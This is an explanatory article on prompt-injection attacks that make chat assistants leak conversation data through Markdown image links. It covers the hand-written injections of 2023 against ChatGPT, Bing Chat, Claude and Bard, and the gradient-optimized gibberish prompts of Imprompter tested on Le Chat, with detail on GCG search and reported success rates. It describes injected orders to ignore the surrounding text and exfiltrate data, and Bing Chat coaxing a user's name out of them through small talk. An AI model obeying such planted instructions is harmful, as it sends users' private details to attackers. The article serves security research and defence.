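# Unreadable optimized prompts that make chat assistants leak personal data through image links

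## How an image link in a chat reply can leak data, and the first attacks of 2023

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat (made by the French company Mistral) write their replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation that a chat interface turns into headings, links and images. Unless the vendor prevents it, an image in a reply can come from any server on the internet. To show the image, the user's browser sends that server a request containing the image's whole address. So if an attacker gets the assistant to write private details from the conversation into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the attacker receives those details. This is an image-link leak, which Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, calls Markdown exfiltration.

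Security researchers first described the leak in spring 2023, in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They triggered it with prompts written by hand in ordinary language. In October 2024, Fu, Li and colleagues at UC San Diego and Nanyang Technological University published *Imprompter*, which used an automatic search to find prompts that look like gibberish but still trigger the leak. These optimized prompts make an assistant pick personal data, such as names, contact details and identity numbers, out of a conversation and send it away through an image link. The group demonstrated one of them on Le Chat.

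The search changed the prompt, but the data left the chat by the same route as in 2023.

### One request, step by step

Fu and colleagues describe a chat assistant as having two parts, a language model and a runtime environment that supplies the chat window and the tools. The model only produces text. The runtime scans that text for certain patterns and acts on them. When it finds the pattern for a web search, for instance, it runs the search and feeds the results back to the model. The Markdown pattern for an image is an exclamation mark, a caption in square brackets and an address in parentheses. The interface replaces this pattern with the picture, so the user doesn't see the address.

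In an invented example, Marta Lind asks an assistant to improve a letter to her landlord. The letter includes her name and her city, Bergen. An attacker has inserted an instruction into the conversation, and the model follows it.

1. At the end of its reply the model writes a Markdown image. The address starts with the name of the attacker's server and goes on with a path, which reads "Marta%20Lind/Bergen". (The "%20" is the usual way to write a space in a web address.)
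2. The interface recognizes the pattern and puts an image into the chat page at that spot.
3. The browser asks the attacker's server for the file at that path. It doesn't wait for a click, because browsers load the pictures on a web page as a matter of course.
4. The server adds a line to its log, with the time, the path, and the IP address from which the request came. The IP address identifies Marta's internet connection and often gives away roughly where she is.
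5. The server returns a transparent image, one pixel wide and one pixel high. Marta sees the reply and no picture.

The attacker already has the data at step 4. The server doesn't need a file called "Bergen". It can answer every request with the same pixel, which it sends only because a failed image might leave a visible gap or icon in the chat. An encrypted connection doesn't protect Marta, because the attacker's server is at the other end. Her own browser makes the request, so the log shows her IP address rather than that of the company that runs the assistant.

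In Fu and colleagues' example, a job applicant named Alice has more personal data leaked than Marta does. The URL path contains Alice's name, phone number, city and postcode, email address and the job she is applying for.

An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks on it. Both kinds of address can hold only a limited amount of text, which is one reason attackers, in several of their 2023 prompts, requested a short summary of the conversation or its opening words rather than the full text.

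### Tokens, weights, gradients and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end.

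The probabilities depend on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and then leaves fixed.

A gradient is a list of slopes. It gives the rate at which some quantity, such as the probability that the model will write a particular image link, would change with a small change in each of the numbers in the calculation. Developers use gradients during training to adjust the model's weights. An attacker can leave the weights alone and compute the gradient with respect to the prompt, which gives a rough guide to the prompt changes that would make the wanted output more likely. This calculation requires access to the weights. Several companies, including Mistral and Meta, publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone with the hardware can compute gradients on these open-weight models. Outsiders see little of a closed model besides its replies.

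Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token, given the ones before it. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average negative log is $\log 4$ and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4, as it would when choosing evenly among four tokens. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose because hardly any of its tokens follow from what came before, so perplexity is an obvious thing to try in a filter against unreadable prompts.

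The attackers of 2023 needed none of this. They could write down what they wanted in English.

### Who attacks whom

A model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's message, and any web page or file the assistant has opened as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and traces the problem to this mixture. Developers put their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the response as if there were a firm boundary between the two. Current models enforce no such boundary, so a sentence in a web page can work as a command.

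Willison (2024) complained that many people say "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreaking". Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get something from the model that its vendor has forbidden, such as instructions for building a phishing site. Prompt injection is an attack on the user, in which the assistant obeys text written by a third party. In his conference slides *New Important Instructions*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2023) also sorts the threats by attacker, but he groups "direct prompt injection" with jailbreaks and calls the third-party kind "indirect".

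The difference also affects defence. A vendor can train a model to refuse a request for a phishing site and can scan replies for forbidden material, but a name and a city in an image's address aren't forbidden, and many legitimate replies contain both.

### Hidden text on a web page

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed the attacker was the person typing. But assistants had begun to read web pages, emails and documents for their users, so an attacker could leave an instruction in any of these and wait for an assistant to read it.

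The group tried this on Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. They put their instructions in HTML comments, which are text in a page's source that browsers don't display. They kept the pages on their own machines so that strangers wouldn't come across them.

For the personal data test, the researchers wrote an instruction for Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, put the name into the address of a link, and persuade the user to click it. They also played the user. In the session they describe, the user asked about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about plans for the day, then about work. When the user turned out to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community and a personal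 access code, which was the user's name with its letters jumbled.

The prompt stated the goal, but nobody had scripted the small talk or the access code. The model worked out its approach during the conversation. If the user held back the name at first, Bing Chat could return to it in later questions.

This was a clumsy way to get data out, because the user had to volunteer a name and then click the link. The name also came after a hash mark in the address, and browsers don't send that part to the server, so the attacker's page would have needed a script to read it. The user could see the link and everything in the conversation except the instruction. However, Markdown allows any caption on a link, so a harmless caption can hide a strange address.

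The group did not measure success rates and left the question of how often real users would comply to later work. They found the prompts easy to write. Many worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left in their spelling and grammar mistakes to show how little skill was needed. They also found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak prompt, but the model followed similar text when it came from a web page.

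### Text that changes on its way to the clipboard

An image link can leak data without the attacker having to persuade the user to click it. Roman Samoilenko described the first such attack on ChatGPT in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023), and tested it on the version of 14 March 2023.

The attack starts when a visitor copies some text from a web page that the attacker runs. A script on the page intercepts the copying and adds an instruction for ChatGPT to the text in the clipboard. The visitor then pastes everything into ChatGPT, perhaps with a question about the text, and presses Enter. ChatGPT receives the instruction as part of the user's own message.

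Samoilenko used the instruction to make ChatGPT add a transparent one-pixel image to its answer and put text from the chat in the image's address. In one demonstration, he first asked ChatGPT to repair a few lines of Python, and the image request then sent the repaired code to his server. In a second version, ChatGPT added an image to each of its later answers, with the user's latest message in the address. The server collected Samoilenko's test questions about the world's tallest building and the first president of the United States.

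He acknowledged that the attack was not reliable, because ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next and a prompt that works once may fail the next time. The topic of the conversation and the position of the instruction in the pasted text also affected the result. Recent messages and code were easy to take, but he found it very difficult to make ChatGPT leak passwords or API keys (the codes programs use to log in to a service). But the Python function in his own demonstration, which checked a login, had a user name and a password written into it, and these leaked with the rest of the code.

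The victim's only good chance to notice the attack was before sending the message, when the added instruction was visible in plain English in the input box. Samoilenko assumed that very few people read pasted text before sending it, and his first piece of advice was to look over what one has copied. The image in the reply was practically invisible, although he thought that a slow, long-winded reply might make the user suspicious. Greshake and colleagues cite his attack as an example of an injection that users deliver themselves.

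### Rehberger's reports

Rehberger found the same weakness in ChatGPT a few days after Samoilenko, without knowing of his work. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* also credits the two men with independent discoveries. Over the rest of 2023, Rehberger reported image-link leaks to one vendor after another. In most of his attacks, the assistant fetched the instruction itself or the user supplied it in a file, so the user no longer had to paste it into the chat.

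Rehberger reported the Bing Chat vulnerability to Microsoft on 8 April. In *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the instruction is part of the text of a web page that the user discusses with the assistant. An attacker could place it there through a comment or an advertisement, without the page owner's involvement. Rehberger instructed Bing Chat to carry on normally for two turns and then write an image link containing a summary of the page and the chat in about 200 characters, plus any passwords on the page. His server received a secret that he had placed further down the same page. Because of the delay, the image arrives in a reply that seems unrelated to reading the page, which could make the attack harder for a victim to notice.

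The ChatGPT report followed a day later. ChatGPT had just acquired plugins, add-ons that could fetch a web page or the transcript of a YouTube video. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* describes how someone who controls such a page can make the model summarize the conversation and append the summary to an image address. The text that reached his server included a made-up secret from earlier in the chat. The plugin did not need that part of the conversation, and Rehberger asked why plugins should have access to all of it. In a related test, text from outside made ChatGPT call a second plugin, Expedia's, and search for flights.

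In the July attack on Claude, the instruction came in a file. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* reproduces the document, a short biography of Albert Einstein. It includes an order to ignore the surrounding text and print an image whose address contains a twenty-word summary of the user's earlier messages. The order appears in the middle of a paragraph, between the newspaper headlines about Einstein's theory and the sentence about his Nobel Prize. A user who read the whole biography before uploading it would have seen the order, but people tend to upload documents to an assistant to avoid reading them.

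Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, gained access to users' documents and emails that autumn. An attacker can share a Google Doc with someone who never asked for it, and if Bard brings that document into a conversation, it also brings in any instructions the document contains. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger disguised his instructions as a notice from a legal department to everyone reading the document. Bard then put the first twenty words of the conversation into an image address. Rehberger needed ten tries and had to add examples of the format he wanted. Because Bard loaded images only from Google's own domains, he also had to find a way to record the requests on a Google server. He reported the problem on 19 September.

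Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* covers a developer tool that could not fetch outside text when Rehberger reported the vulnerability in August, so the attack depended mostly on users pasting in text from elsewhere, much as in Samoilenko's case. Rehberger rated the severity as medium, while Google rated the impact as high and the likelihood as low.

In December, Rehberger gave a live demonstration with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and offer to others. The attacker had configured the assistant itself, and when a volunteer chatted with it, Rehberger's server received details of the conversation. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the volunteer had agreed to take part but was not too amused by the result.

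For demonstration purposes, Rehberger wrote several of his prompts to make the attack visible in the reply. Bing Chat, Claude and Bard all printed a line saying that the injection had succeeded, and Claude also used a false name. A real attacker would leave this out. The user would then see an answer with a tiny or empty image in it, or perhaps an answer that ignored the question.

These reports show that the leak was possible in each product, but not how reliably it worked. Rehberger gives no success rates, and his victims were test accounts or people who had agreed to take part. The reports are better evidence of how common the weakness was. By November 2023, his slides listed seven affected products from five companies, all since fixed except ChatGPT. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT still automatically loaded Markdown images from web pages it had just summarized.

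### Prompts that anyone could read

Greshake's group, Samoilenko and Rehberger hid their instructions in different places, but they wrote nearly all of them in plain English. A person reading them could see that the assistant was supposed to take something from the conversation and put it into a given web address. A user could catch the instructions by reading a document before uploading it, and a vendor could search incoming text for similar sentences. A researcher who found such a prompt on a website could recognize it as hostile without running it.

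In a partial exception, Greshake and colleagues converted one of their Bing Chat prompts into Base64, an encoding that turns any text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bing Chat decoded the prompt and followed it. Nobody can read Base64 at a glance, but the string had to come with a short request in English to decode it, which looks odd in itself, and any free decoding tool can recover the original wording.

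In his slides from December 2023, Rehberger lists techniques that a person can carry out by hand, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or switching languages. He also lists an "algorithmic" technique, with gradient descent as an example, but doesn't use it in his own reports.

Ten months later, *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (Willison, 2024) showed two prompts from Fu and colleagues' work one after the other. The hand-written one is a terse English instruction to put a few keywords from the conversation into the address of an image. The optimized one contains the name of the attacker's server and bits of broken English, scattered among Chinese, Japanese and Russian fragments and stray punctuation, with no original wording to decode.

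## How gradient search produces a prompt people cannot read

A year before *Imprompter*, six of its seven researchers used gradients to make a model leak a conversation, with a picture instead of text. In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered ordinary pictures so that a model given one would answer the user's question and then add a tool call chosen by the attacker, such as an instruction to the surrounding software to send an email.

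### Pictures first

A digital picture is a grid of points, each with three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. An attacker can change any of these numbers by a tiny amount. The gradient shows which numbers to raise and which to lower to make the output the attacker wants more likely. The attacker adjusts them all slightly, computes the gradient again, and repeats this thousands of times. This is gradient descent applied to the picture instead of the model's weights.

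An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in both papers, holds about 150,000 numbers. Changes too small to see can add up across that many numbers to a large change in the model's output. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* calls visual input a weak link because it is continuous and has so many dimensions.

The 2023 attack ran on LLaMA Adapter, an open-weight model that converts a picture into token-like entries and processes them together with the user's text. Fu and colleagues searched for changes to the picture that would reduce a quantity called the loss. The loss was higher when the tool call was less likely, when a normal answer to the user's question was less likely, and when the picture differed more from the original. A picture with a low loss therefore looked unchanged and led the model to produce a sensible answer along with a tool call, which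 the software would carry out without displaying it.

They tried five targets. Three were fixed commands to an email tool. The fourth was a flight booking full of brackets and quotation marks. The fifth, which they took from Samoilenko's attack, was a Markdown image whose address contained a copy of what the user had typed.

When users asked about the picture, the model wrote valid email commands in 86 to 100% of trials, compared with 31 to 78% when they asked unrelated questions. Getting it to write the image link was much harder. It never did so with one of the three pictures, and with the other two it wrote a valid link in 23 to 34% of trials. The link contained an exact copy of the user's text in at most 10% of trials. These figures come from the best of three runs, because runs that differed only in random seed could end in a nearly perfect attack or a complete failure.

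In 2024 Fu and colleagues tried pictures again alongside their text prompts, using PaliGemma, an open-weight Google model with 3 billion weights. The model only had to send a few keywords from the conversation, whereas the 2023 target was a copy of the user's words. The six starting pictures were an AI-generated llama, four stock photographs and a plain white square. After the search, PaliGemma wrote a valid call in 82.0 to 87.8% of trials, depending on the picture. Of the words it sent, 73 to 86% appeared in the conversation.

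The model was different and the target easier than in 2023, so the higher figures don't show that the method improved that much. The group also no longer required the picture to stay close to the original. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and people typically can't see a difference above 0.9, the 2023 pictures scored around 0.9 and the 2024 pictures between 0.58 and 0.79. The speckle was hardest to notice on a photograph of donuts, with its dotted frosting and blurred background. Fu and colleagues made no attempt to hide the speckle, reasoning that nobody can tell by looking at it what it will make a model do.

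They did not test the pictures on any commercial product, and it remained unclear whether a picture made for PaliGemma would work on a chat assistant with a different vision model. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) later reported that altered pictures that look the same as the originals can steer several open models and cause privacy breaches, among other effects.

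### A different target for every conversation

For the text version, the attacker needs a collection of example conversations and, for each one, the exact output that the model should write. In the invented case of Marta Lind and her landlord, the target is an image link that ends in "Marta%20Lind/Bergen". In the next conversation the user has another name and lives somewhere else, so the link has a different ending. One and the same prompt has to produce all of these links. The main part of the loss is therefore an average over the conversations:

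$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P\left(y_j \mid c_j, x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c_j$ is the $j$-th of the $N$ conversations, and $y_j$ is the target for that conversation. $P$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $y_j$ after reading the conversation and the prompt. It is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens, each given everything before it. To compute it, the attacker's software feeds the finished target to the model and reads off the probability the model gave each token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The loss would be zero if $P$ were 1 for every target.

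The targets have to differ between conversations because the prompt has to work on strangers. If Fu and colleagues had used one fixed link for all conversations, the search would have found a prompt that makes the model write that link, and the attacker's server would have received the same text from everybody. When each conversation has its own target, the loss falls far only if the prompt makes the model look for the data in the conversation. To prepare the targets for the personal data prompts, the group first marked the personal data by hand in real conversations about job and visa applications.

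Jailbreak searches have an easier target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a string of tokens that a user could add after a normally refused request, so that the model would begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. A model that begins this way tends to continue with the forbidden content, so the search only has to secure the first few words.

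An attacker who wants an image link needs to control more than the model's opening words. A model that has begun with "Sure, here are the keywords" will probably list them in an ordinary sentence, which sends no data to anyone. The link must also be formatted exactly. If one bracket is missing, the chat interface treats the link as text, so the browser makes no request and the user sees a strange address with their own name in it.

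The loss above takes little account of this, because it treats a token in the middle of a phone number much like the parenthesis on which the whole link depends. Fu and colleagues therefore added a second term for the part that every target has in common, from the exclamation mark to the name of the attacker's server. If $y_{\text{syn}}$ is this shared opening, the term is

$$L_{\text{syn}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P\left(y_{\text{syn}} \mid c_j, x\right)$$

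and the search minimizes the sum

$$L_{\text{joint}}(x) = L(x) + \lambda \, L_{\text{syn}}(x)$$

where the attacker chooses the weight $\lambda$.

An invented example with a single conversation shows the effect. With prompt 1, the model writes the opening with probability 0.9 and then the right data with probability 0.1. With prompt 2, both probabilities are 0.3. The whole target has a probability of 0.09 with either prompt, so $L$ is 2.41 for both. But $L_{\text{syn}}$ is 0.11 for prompt 1 and 1.20 for prompt 2, so with any positive $\lambda$ the search ranks prompt 1 higher.

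The attacker should prefer it too. With prompt 1, nine replies in ten at least start a proper link, and a link with a misspelt street or a missing phone number still delivers everything else. With prompt 2, seven replies in ten never get that far. (The closing parenthesis comes after the data, so only $L$ covers it.)

The extra term isn't always necessary. Two of the paper's twelve optimized prompts came from runs without it and still produced valid tool calls in 87% and 92% of trials. Both were optimized to make GLM-4, the open-weight relative of the Chinese assistant ChatGLM, call its web browsing tool.

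### One step of the search

An attacker can't adjust a word slightly, as they could a pixel, because there is no token halfway between "letter" and "window". Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search that Zou and colleagues introduced and Fu and colleagues adapted, therefore uses the gradient only to choose which token swaps to try.

Gradient search represents each position in the prompt as a set of weights, one for every token in the vocabulary. In a real prompt, one weight in each set is 1 and the rest are 0. However, the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, and the rest of the calculation would work just as well on a mixture of two such lists. The attacker can therefore calculate how the loss would change if the weight for "window" rose slightly and the weight for "letter" fell slightly. The gradient gives this information for every token at every position, and computing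 it takes a single backward pass through the model.

In a small example, the vocabulary has five tokens, A, B, C, D and E, and the two-token prompt "A B" has a loss of 4.0. There are eight ways to change one token. The gradient score in the table uses the slopes to estimate how much a full swap would change the loss, so a swap with a negative score should lower it. The shortlist contains the two swaps with the lowest scores at each position.

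| Prompt after the swap | Gradient score | On the shortlist | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C B | −1.8 | yes | 4.3 |
| D B | −0.9 | yes | 3.4 |
| B B | −0.3 | no | |
| E B | +0.6 | no | |
| A E | −1.1 | yes | 3.0 |
| A C | −0.4 | yes | 3.7 |
| A A | +0.2 | no | |
| A D | +0.5 | no | |

The step then goes as follows.

1. The software computes the gradient at "A B" and from it the eight scores.
2. It puts C and D on the shortlist for the first position, and E and C for the second.
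3. It runs the model on each of the four shortlisted prompts and computes their true losses.
4. It keeps the prompt with the lowest true loss, which is "A E" at 3.0, and starts again from there with a new gradient.

"C B" had by far the best score. The slopes predicted a loss of 2.2, but the true loss is 4.3, so an attacker who relied on the scores would have ended up with a worse prompt than at the start. A slope describes how the loss changes when one switch is turned up slightly from the starting point. A swap turns one switch fully off and another fully on, and the loss may not keep following the slope over that distance. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes the same two-step method, which uses the gradient only to pick a set of promising candidates and then chooses among them by their actual loss.

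Testing all eight swaps would have been easy in this example. With a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about five million possible swaps, and testing each one means running the model on every conversation in the sample. That would take too much computation, so GCG needs the shortlist. In practice, even the shortlist is too long to test in full, so the software draws candidates from it at random, and two runs from the same starting text can end in different prompts.

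The best swap was at the second position. AutoPrompt, an older method that also ranks swaps by gradient, picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. If it had picked the first position, its best result would have been "D B" at 3.4. Zou and colleagues changed little else, and they were surprised by how much difference this change made. In their comparison, GCG made an open-weight model write the exact target string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. Two other gradient methods failed in every case.

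Fu and colleagues had to make GCG work with multi-turn conversations and varying targets. Computing the loss on all conversations at every step would have been too slow, so their software draws a new random sample each time. A prompt may score well on one sample only because those conversations happened to be easy. The software therefore keeps a small pool of the best prompts so far and rescores them at each step on the same sample as the new candidates. At the end, the researchers test the whole pool on conversations the search hasn't used.

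### Where the gibberish comes from

Fu and colleagues deliberately left readability out of $L_{\text{joint}}$ and changed the search procedure instead. The gibberish arises partly by itself, because the loss does not require the prompt to be grammatical or to stay in one language. If replacing an English verb with a fragment of Russian lowers the loss, the search makes the replacement.

The result also depends on the starting text. Jailbreak searches usually start from a row of exclamation marks. This makes progress almost impossible when the target is a correct link containing the right data, because no single swap brings the prompt noticeably closer to producing one. So Fu and colleagues started from a rough English description of what they wanted the model to do. They scattered punctuation marks through it, which gave the search more positions to change. The search then replaced the description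 bit by bit.

A prompt that starts this way may still be partly readable when the search ends, so in some runs the researchers barred English words as replacements. This vocabulary mask leaves the search with tokens from other languages, such as Russian, Chinese or Hindi, and with unusual symbols. English words already in the prompt stay until the search replaces them. In all runs, the researchers also barred the special tokens that a model reserves for its own use, such as those that mark the end of a message, because these could cause unexpected behaviour in a real product.

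The mask matters less than one might expect. Seven of the twelve prompts came from runs without it, including both prompts that the group tried on Le Chat. In those two, the search picked up foreign fragments even though all the English words were available. The paper includes three pairs of prompts, one made with the mask and one without, for the same model, tool and kind of data. The masked prompt has higher perplexity in two pairs and slightly lower perplexity in the third, though the prompts in each pair also started from different text.

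The researchers needed two runs to produce the personal data prompt they used on Le Chat. They tested both on Mistral Nemo, an open-weight model, and measured perplexity with Llama 3.1 70B, which gives ordinary prose a score below 10.

| Stage | Perplexity | Valid links on Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| English description with added punctuation | 128 | 77.2% |
| After the first run | 1,905 | 97.2% |
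| After the researchers blanked out telling words | 2,170 | 0% |
| After the second run | 7,489 | 100% |

The first run produced a prompt that worked, but several readable words revealed its purpose. When the researchers replaced these words with punctuation marks, Mistral Nemo stopped writing valid links. In the second run, the search filled the gaps with tokens that had the same effect as the missing words but didn't resemble them. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a prompt doesn't need its readable parts to steer a model.

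The finished prompt is still partly readable because it contains the server's name and some broken English. Fu and colleagues concede that someone who already knows what the prompt does can find traces of that purpose in the text, but they maintain that this works only in hindsight.

### What a run costs

Fu and colleagues needed a single graphics processor (GPU) with 48 GB of memory, which fits in a workstation, to run the search on Mistral Nemo (12 billion weights) or GLM-4 (9 billion). For Llama 3.1 70B, they needed three data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each. Nine of the twelve runs finished within a day. The fastest took about six hours and the slowest took 44.

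The personal data prompt for Le Chat took 60 hours of computing on one card: the 44-hour run, then a second run of 16 hours. The total computing time for the project was higher, because the paper gives times only for the prompts it prints, which were the best ones. The group advises trying several settings and repeating runs, since the random choices in the search make the outcome uncertain. For the GLM-4 personal data prompts, the group built the starting texts from earlier failed attempts.

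Still, an attacker has to run the search only once. The finished prompt is a few lines of text that also work on conversations not used in the search, so the attacker can reuse it on new victims.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation this search requires. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the backward pass with an estimate of the gradient, calculated from the ordinary forward pass with little extra computation. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) lets the switches take values between off and on during the search, much as pixels can, and reports running about 33 times as fast as GCG with slightly better results. That comparison used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. *TAO-Attack* (2026), another proposed improvement, also relies on Llama 2 and on Vicuna, a model derived from it. Gains on models this old are weak evidence about current ones. *Claudini*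 (2026) reports that automated research has also discovered new attack algorithms of this kind.

### The same search on models of 2025 and 2026

GCG remains the usual point of comparison. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long texts, uses it to represent all attacks that search for their prompts automatically. Of the 37 works on prompt injection in the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 14 use automatic search, and six of these use gradients.

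GCG has done less well on newer models, at least as a jailbreak. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open-weight models and had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were harmful. The attack succeeded in 62.6% of cases on a Qwen model with half a billion weights, 39.9% on a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. On GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate was higher, at 12.3%, when the harmful request was for computer code.

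Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack with gradients, but their three models come from different companies and differ in much besides size. For example, GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers, unlike the two smaller models. The group also kept its searches short to save computing time.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a GCG string meant to work on many different requests failed on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, and did better on Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen models complied, but their replies were about unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Zou and colleagues had warned about this weakness of using a friendly opening as the target. If a search aims only for the word "sure", it may find a string that makes the model tell a joke instead of answering the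 request.

In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), GCG had no success on Llama 3 8B. However, the experimenters stopped every attack after one hour, and Fu and colleagues' fastest run took six hours.

It's doubtful whether these failures would carry over to image links. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* also found that success fell as models grew, and suggests that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, which would make it harder to suppress. But an image link doesn't set off a refusal. On Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than three times the size of GPT-OSS-20B, Fu and colleagues' prompts still produced valid tool calls in about 80% of trials. However, a plain English instruction achieved 72% on the same model, so the search had little resistance to overcome.

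*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) is closer to the image-link leak and adapts GCG to assistants that call tools. It describes the exact text of a tool call as a naive choice of target. Fu and colleagues chose this target, and it worked well enough on the models of 2024. *Pair-Aware Optimization* (October 2026) also attacks assistants with tools, combining gradients with gradient-free search.

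*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human attackers still consistently do better than automated attacks in tests of leading models, especially against defences that change or systems too complex for current search methods.

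## The test on Mistral's Le Chat

Fu and colleagues didn't know the exact weights of the model behind Le Chat, so they couldn't compute gradients on it. They assumed it was similar to Mistral Nemo, where they could compute gradients, and optimized their prompts on that model. They then tried the best prompts on Le Chat's website.

Two experiments tested these prompts on Le Chat. In the first, the prompt was meant to make Le Chat send out a few keywords from an ordinary conversation, and Le Chat wrote a valid image link in 84.7% of cases. In the second, the prompt was meant to make it send out the user's personal data. Le Chat wrote a valid link every time, and on average the link contained about 40% of the personal details in the conversation.

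The researchers chose their targets by three criteria. The vendor had to have published a model from the same family as the one in the product. The assistant had to be able to contact any web address, such as through a browsing tool or Markdown images. The published model had to fit on the researchers' available graphics cards. Le Chat and ChatGLM met all three, so the results apply to assistants whose vendors have published a closely related model.

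The researchers used a script to operate the Le Chat website through a browser and collect the replies. Le Chat's daily limit allowed only about 35 test conversations a day, so they ran each conversation once. In the keyword test on their own machines, they ran each one three times and averaged the results.

### Keywords from ordinary conversations

The conversations for the keyword test came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 53,000 chats that people had with ChatGPT in late 2022 and early 2023. The group used the first 100 for the search, leaving out trivial ones such as "Hello!", and the last 100 for testing. They dropped two test conversations because the products flagged them as harmful, which left 98.

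The researchers asked Mistral Nemo itself for a couple of keywords for each training conversation and used them in the target links. This was quicker than choosing keywords by hand. It also made the search easier, because the prompt only had to bring out words that the model already identified as keywords.

They scored the replies in three ways. One of these, syntax correctness, is the share of replies with a valid image link to the attacker's address. The software checks each reply against a fixed text pattern, so the score counts links the model wrote, not requests that reached the server. The distinction made little difference on Le Chat at the time, because its interface loaded external images.

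Precision in this test is the share of words in the link that also occur in the conversation. The software ignores filler words and reduces the others to their stems, so different forms of a word match. It sometimes misses a match, for example between "irritation" and "irritated", so the true precision is a little higher than reported. But any other word from the conversation counts, even if it is unimportant.

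For the third score, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the conversation and the words from the link, and asked whether the words captured some of the conversation's keywords. One good keyword is enough for a yes, so this test is easy to pass. A reply without a valid link counts as a no. They found GPT-4o's answers unreliable and treated this score as secondary.

| Keyword prompt | Mistral Nemo | Le Chat |
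|---|---|---|
| Valid links | 90.0% | 84.7% |
| Precision | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o recognizes a keyword | 83.7% | 66.3% |

The 84.7% on Le Chat is 83 of 98 conversations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 91%, so the drop from 90.0% may be chance. Precision fell by more, 17 percentage points, and Fu and colleagues understate this drop when they call it slight and not significant.

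They suspect that the format of the replies is the cause. During the search, the assistant's replies were all plain text, whereas assistants like Le Chat often reply with code blocks, search results or generated charts. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a difference between the two models could have had the same effect.

GPT-4o identified a keyword in 65 conversations, so about one in five of the 83 links Le Chat wrote contained nothing that GPT-4o identified as a keyword.

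### Personal data from job and visa applications

For the personal data test, Fu and colleagues used WildChat, another collection of real chatbot conversations. Other researchers had already sorted the private information in it by type. Fu and colleagues took all 49 conversations about job, visa and other applications that contained real personal data, and replaced redacted details with fake ones. They used 24 for the search and 25 for testing.

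The test conversations contained an average of 7.4 personal items each. People who want help with a cover letter or a visa form tend to type in their name, address and phone number. Most other chats contain far less personal information, so the results reflect conditions that favor the attacker.

The target links also included some context, such as the purpose of the application, which makes precision harder to interpret. In this test, precision is the share of terms in the link that are personal data from the conversation, and recall is the share of the conversation's personal data that ends up in the link.

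The link in the example of Alice, the job applicant, contains four personal items and one piece of context, the job. Precision is therefore 4/5, or 80%, even though the attacker wanted all five terms. If Alice's conversation contained eight personal items, recall would be 4/8, or 50%.

For comparison, the researchers also tried a hand-written prompt, a plain English instruction to collect the same information and put it into an image link. They ran both prompts on the same 25 conversations.

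| | Optimized, Mistral Nemo | Optimized, Le Chat | Plain English, Mistral Nemo | Plain English, Le Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid links | 100% | 100% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Precision | 79.8% | 70.4% | 85.4% | 80.2% |
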